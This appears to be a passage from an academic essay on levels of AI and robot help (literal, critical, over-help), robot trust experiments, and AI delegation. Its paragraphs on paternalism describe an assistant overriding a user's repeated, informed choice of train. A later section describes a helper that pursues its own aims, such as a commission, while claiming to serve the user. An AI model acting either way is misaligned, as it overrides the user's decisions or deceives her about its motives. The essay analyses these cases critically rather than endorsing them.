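Even among goals that Y does have, someone has to decide which comes first. Conte lists what an assistant may have to consider when it goes beyond a request: current goals that the task could disturb, goals that the user is likely to acquire, and interests that conflict with what the user now wants. She doubts that calculating the user's utility would be enough to decide between them. New information changes people's preferences, and people sometimes refuse to give up one goal for another even when doing so would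 give them more utility.

Often X can simply tell Y what she has overlooked. If X reminds her of the appointment and she replies that she will postpone it and wants the 9:00, X no longer has a forgotten goal to protect. If X still books no train, X may be serving a goal that Y really has, but giving it a priority she has rejected. The same is true of critical help if X books the 8:30 after Y has heard about the delays and repeated her request. It seems reasonable to call this paternalism. The definition of adoption does not rule out such help, because it makes X's goal depend on Y having that goal, not on how much the goal matters to her.

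X cannot always ask. A visitor with a dangerous heartbeat may be unable to answer, and few people would blame the robot for calling an ambulance. But when there is time to ask, it matters a great deal whether X proposes another plan or carries it out. Falcone and Castelfranchi mention both possibilities, but their levels of help do not distinguish proposing a plan from carrying it out.

According to the lecture notes, Castelfranchi speaks of a "tutelary role" when X looks after Y's interests even against her current goals, as parents and teachers do. He considers this role crucial in society and worries about who will fill it with AI, and for whom. He asks who judges what is better for us, and whether agents that decide "for us" will do so for our good or merely in our place. A recommender system that knows its user well might use this knowledge on behalf of the seller. As a consumer, he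 would want a trainer that makes him reflect on why he is choosing a product and who is trying to persuade him, not a navigator that tells him what to buy.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models addresses the same problem, though the comparison implies no influence. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to people's underlying goals while respecting their right to make decisions within their own purview. When Claude declines a request, it may suggest a safer route to the underlying goal, which would be critical help in Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, but it should not do something else unless asked.

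### Experiments with robots

Cantucci, Falcone and Marini tested critical help on 84 visitors to the Palazzo delle Esposizioni in Rome. Nao, a small humanoid robot, asked each visitor about their favourite and least favourite artistic periods and their tolerance for crowds. It then presented two tours of a virtual museum on a screen, in an order that varied between visitors. For the literal-help tour, Nao chose the most important works from the visitor's preferred period. For the critical-help tour, it also considered major works from other periods and weighed them against how crowded their rooms were. The experimenters simulated the crowds with background noise and disturbed images.

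In *Effects of Robot's Adaptive Autonomy on Users Experience in a Museum Scenario*, Cantucci, Marini and Falcone report visitors' average ratings of each tour on five-point scales. Satisfaction with the tour was 3.17 for literal help and 3.52 for critical help, while satisfaction with the robot's behaviour was 3.82 for literal help and 3.48 for critical help. Visitors apparently preferred the result of critical help but not the way the robot had arrived at it. However, the question about behaviour asked how satisfied they were with the robot's choice compared with the artistic habits they had described, which favoured literal help because it follows those habits by design. The increase in satisfaction with the tour was significant only among visitors who received critical help first, although the discussion in *Redefining User Expectations* describes it as independent of order.

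The visitors also rated their surprise, which matters for entitlement because an entitled helper should not surprise its client. On a scale from −5 (unpleasant) to 5 (pleasant), the ratings averaged 3.25 for literal help and 3.49 for critical help. Since even literal help surprised people, the ratings probably reflect the robot's novelty more than any breach of expectations about its role.

*The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation* (Cantucci, Marini and Falcone, 2025) reports a later experiment on over-help. The 373 participants used a website to tell a Nao robot which pieces to move, and watched videos of it building a tower of four pieces. Each participant saw one of eight versions of the robot, which either completed the tower or failed, behaved agreeably or disagreeably, and gave literal help or over-helped by also moving the next piece.

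The robot's competence had by far the largest effect on cognitive trust, which is trust in its ability and reliability. On a six-point scale, the competent robot averaged 4.61 and the incompetent one 2.96. Over-help raised trust less, and only for the competent robot, which scored 4.77 with over-help and 4.45 with literal help. The incompetent robot's scores, 2.92 and 3.00, did not differ significantly. This fits the theory well enough, since over-help leaves the client's plan unchanged and she has little to object to if the extra step is right.

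Some of the other results are hard to interpret. Participants rated how closely they would guide the robot in a new task, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (every move). The competent robot scored higher, which on this scale would mean closer guidance, but Cantucci and colleagues read it as greater willingness to delegate. They also write that over-help increased affective trust in the disagreeable robot, but the average they report is lower for over-help (2.77) than for literal help (3.13).

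Other groups have since found that people tend to trust robots that take the initiative. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), an in-person pilot study, people trusted a robot that offered help unprompted more than one that only responded when asked, provided that communication worked. Overall task accuracy did not reliably differ, so the greater trust is not evidence that the robot helped more effectively. The experiments in *The influence of robot autonomy on sense of control and trust* (2026) compared helpful autonomy with autonomy that did not change the outcome. Helpful autonomy generally raised trust, but ratings of the robot's cooperativeness formed two clusters. An average like those from the museum could therefore hide two opposite reactions to the same help.

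### Helpers with other aims, or with none of their own

The levels of help assume that X departs from the request for Y's sake. Falcone and Castelfranchi explicitly set aside the possibility that the helper is pursuing its own goals, and their *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* (2000) also leaves out conflicts due to the helper's personal interest. The model therefore does not cover an assistant that books the 8:30 because the train company pays it a commission. To an observer, this looks the same as critical help, and the assistant can cite punctuality whatever its motive. When Y accepts more initiative from her helpers, she also gives more freedom to any helper that is not acting for her sake.

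Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, take up this problem for AI agents that pass tasks to one another and to people. They cite Castelfranchi and Falcone's 1998 work on delegation and their later work on degrees of autonomy. The paper's distinction between atomic execution and open-ended delegation also resembles the one between closed and open tasks. Its definition of delegation combines task allocation with authority, responsibility, accountability and trust, but does not include goal adoption. Because the approach relies on contracts, monitoring and verification to make sure that the agent does the work, there is less need to explain why the agent would take on the goal.

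Even so, Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise ambiguous requests and then challenge the delegator or ask a person to check, rather than simply comply. If every agent in a long chain carries out any request that its safety rules permit, a small misunderstanding at the start can spread through the whole chain. They also classify tasks by how reversible their effects are, which would be a useful addition to the levels of help. Y can exchange a ticket for the wrong train more easily than she can take back a message saying that she will miss the meeting.

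It is also unclear whether a machine built to help adopts goals at all. Castelfranchi distinguishes built-in goals from adopted ones, so to adopt a user's goal, the machine would at least have to be able to decline it. The museum robot is a doubtful case. It represented what visitors wanted, but a random procedure determined which kind of help it gave first, and the experiment gave it no occasion to refuse.

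Falcone and Castelfranchi are more permissive in their 1999 paper, allowing a basic form of adoption between a cognitive agent and a non-cognitive one. This is enough for a designer who wants to compare what a user delegated with what a machine did. On the stricter definition, a machine could provide all five levels of help and still adopt none of its user's goals. Helpful behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether a trained language model adopts them. One would also have to know whether the model represents the user's goal as the user's, and whether anything in it amounts to a motive for serving that goal.
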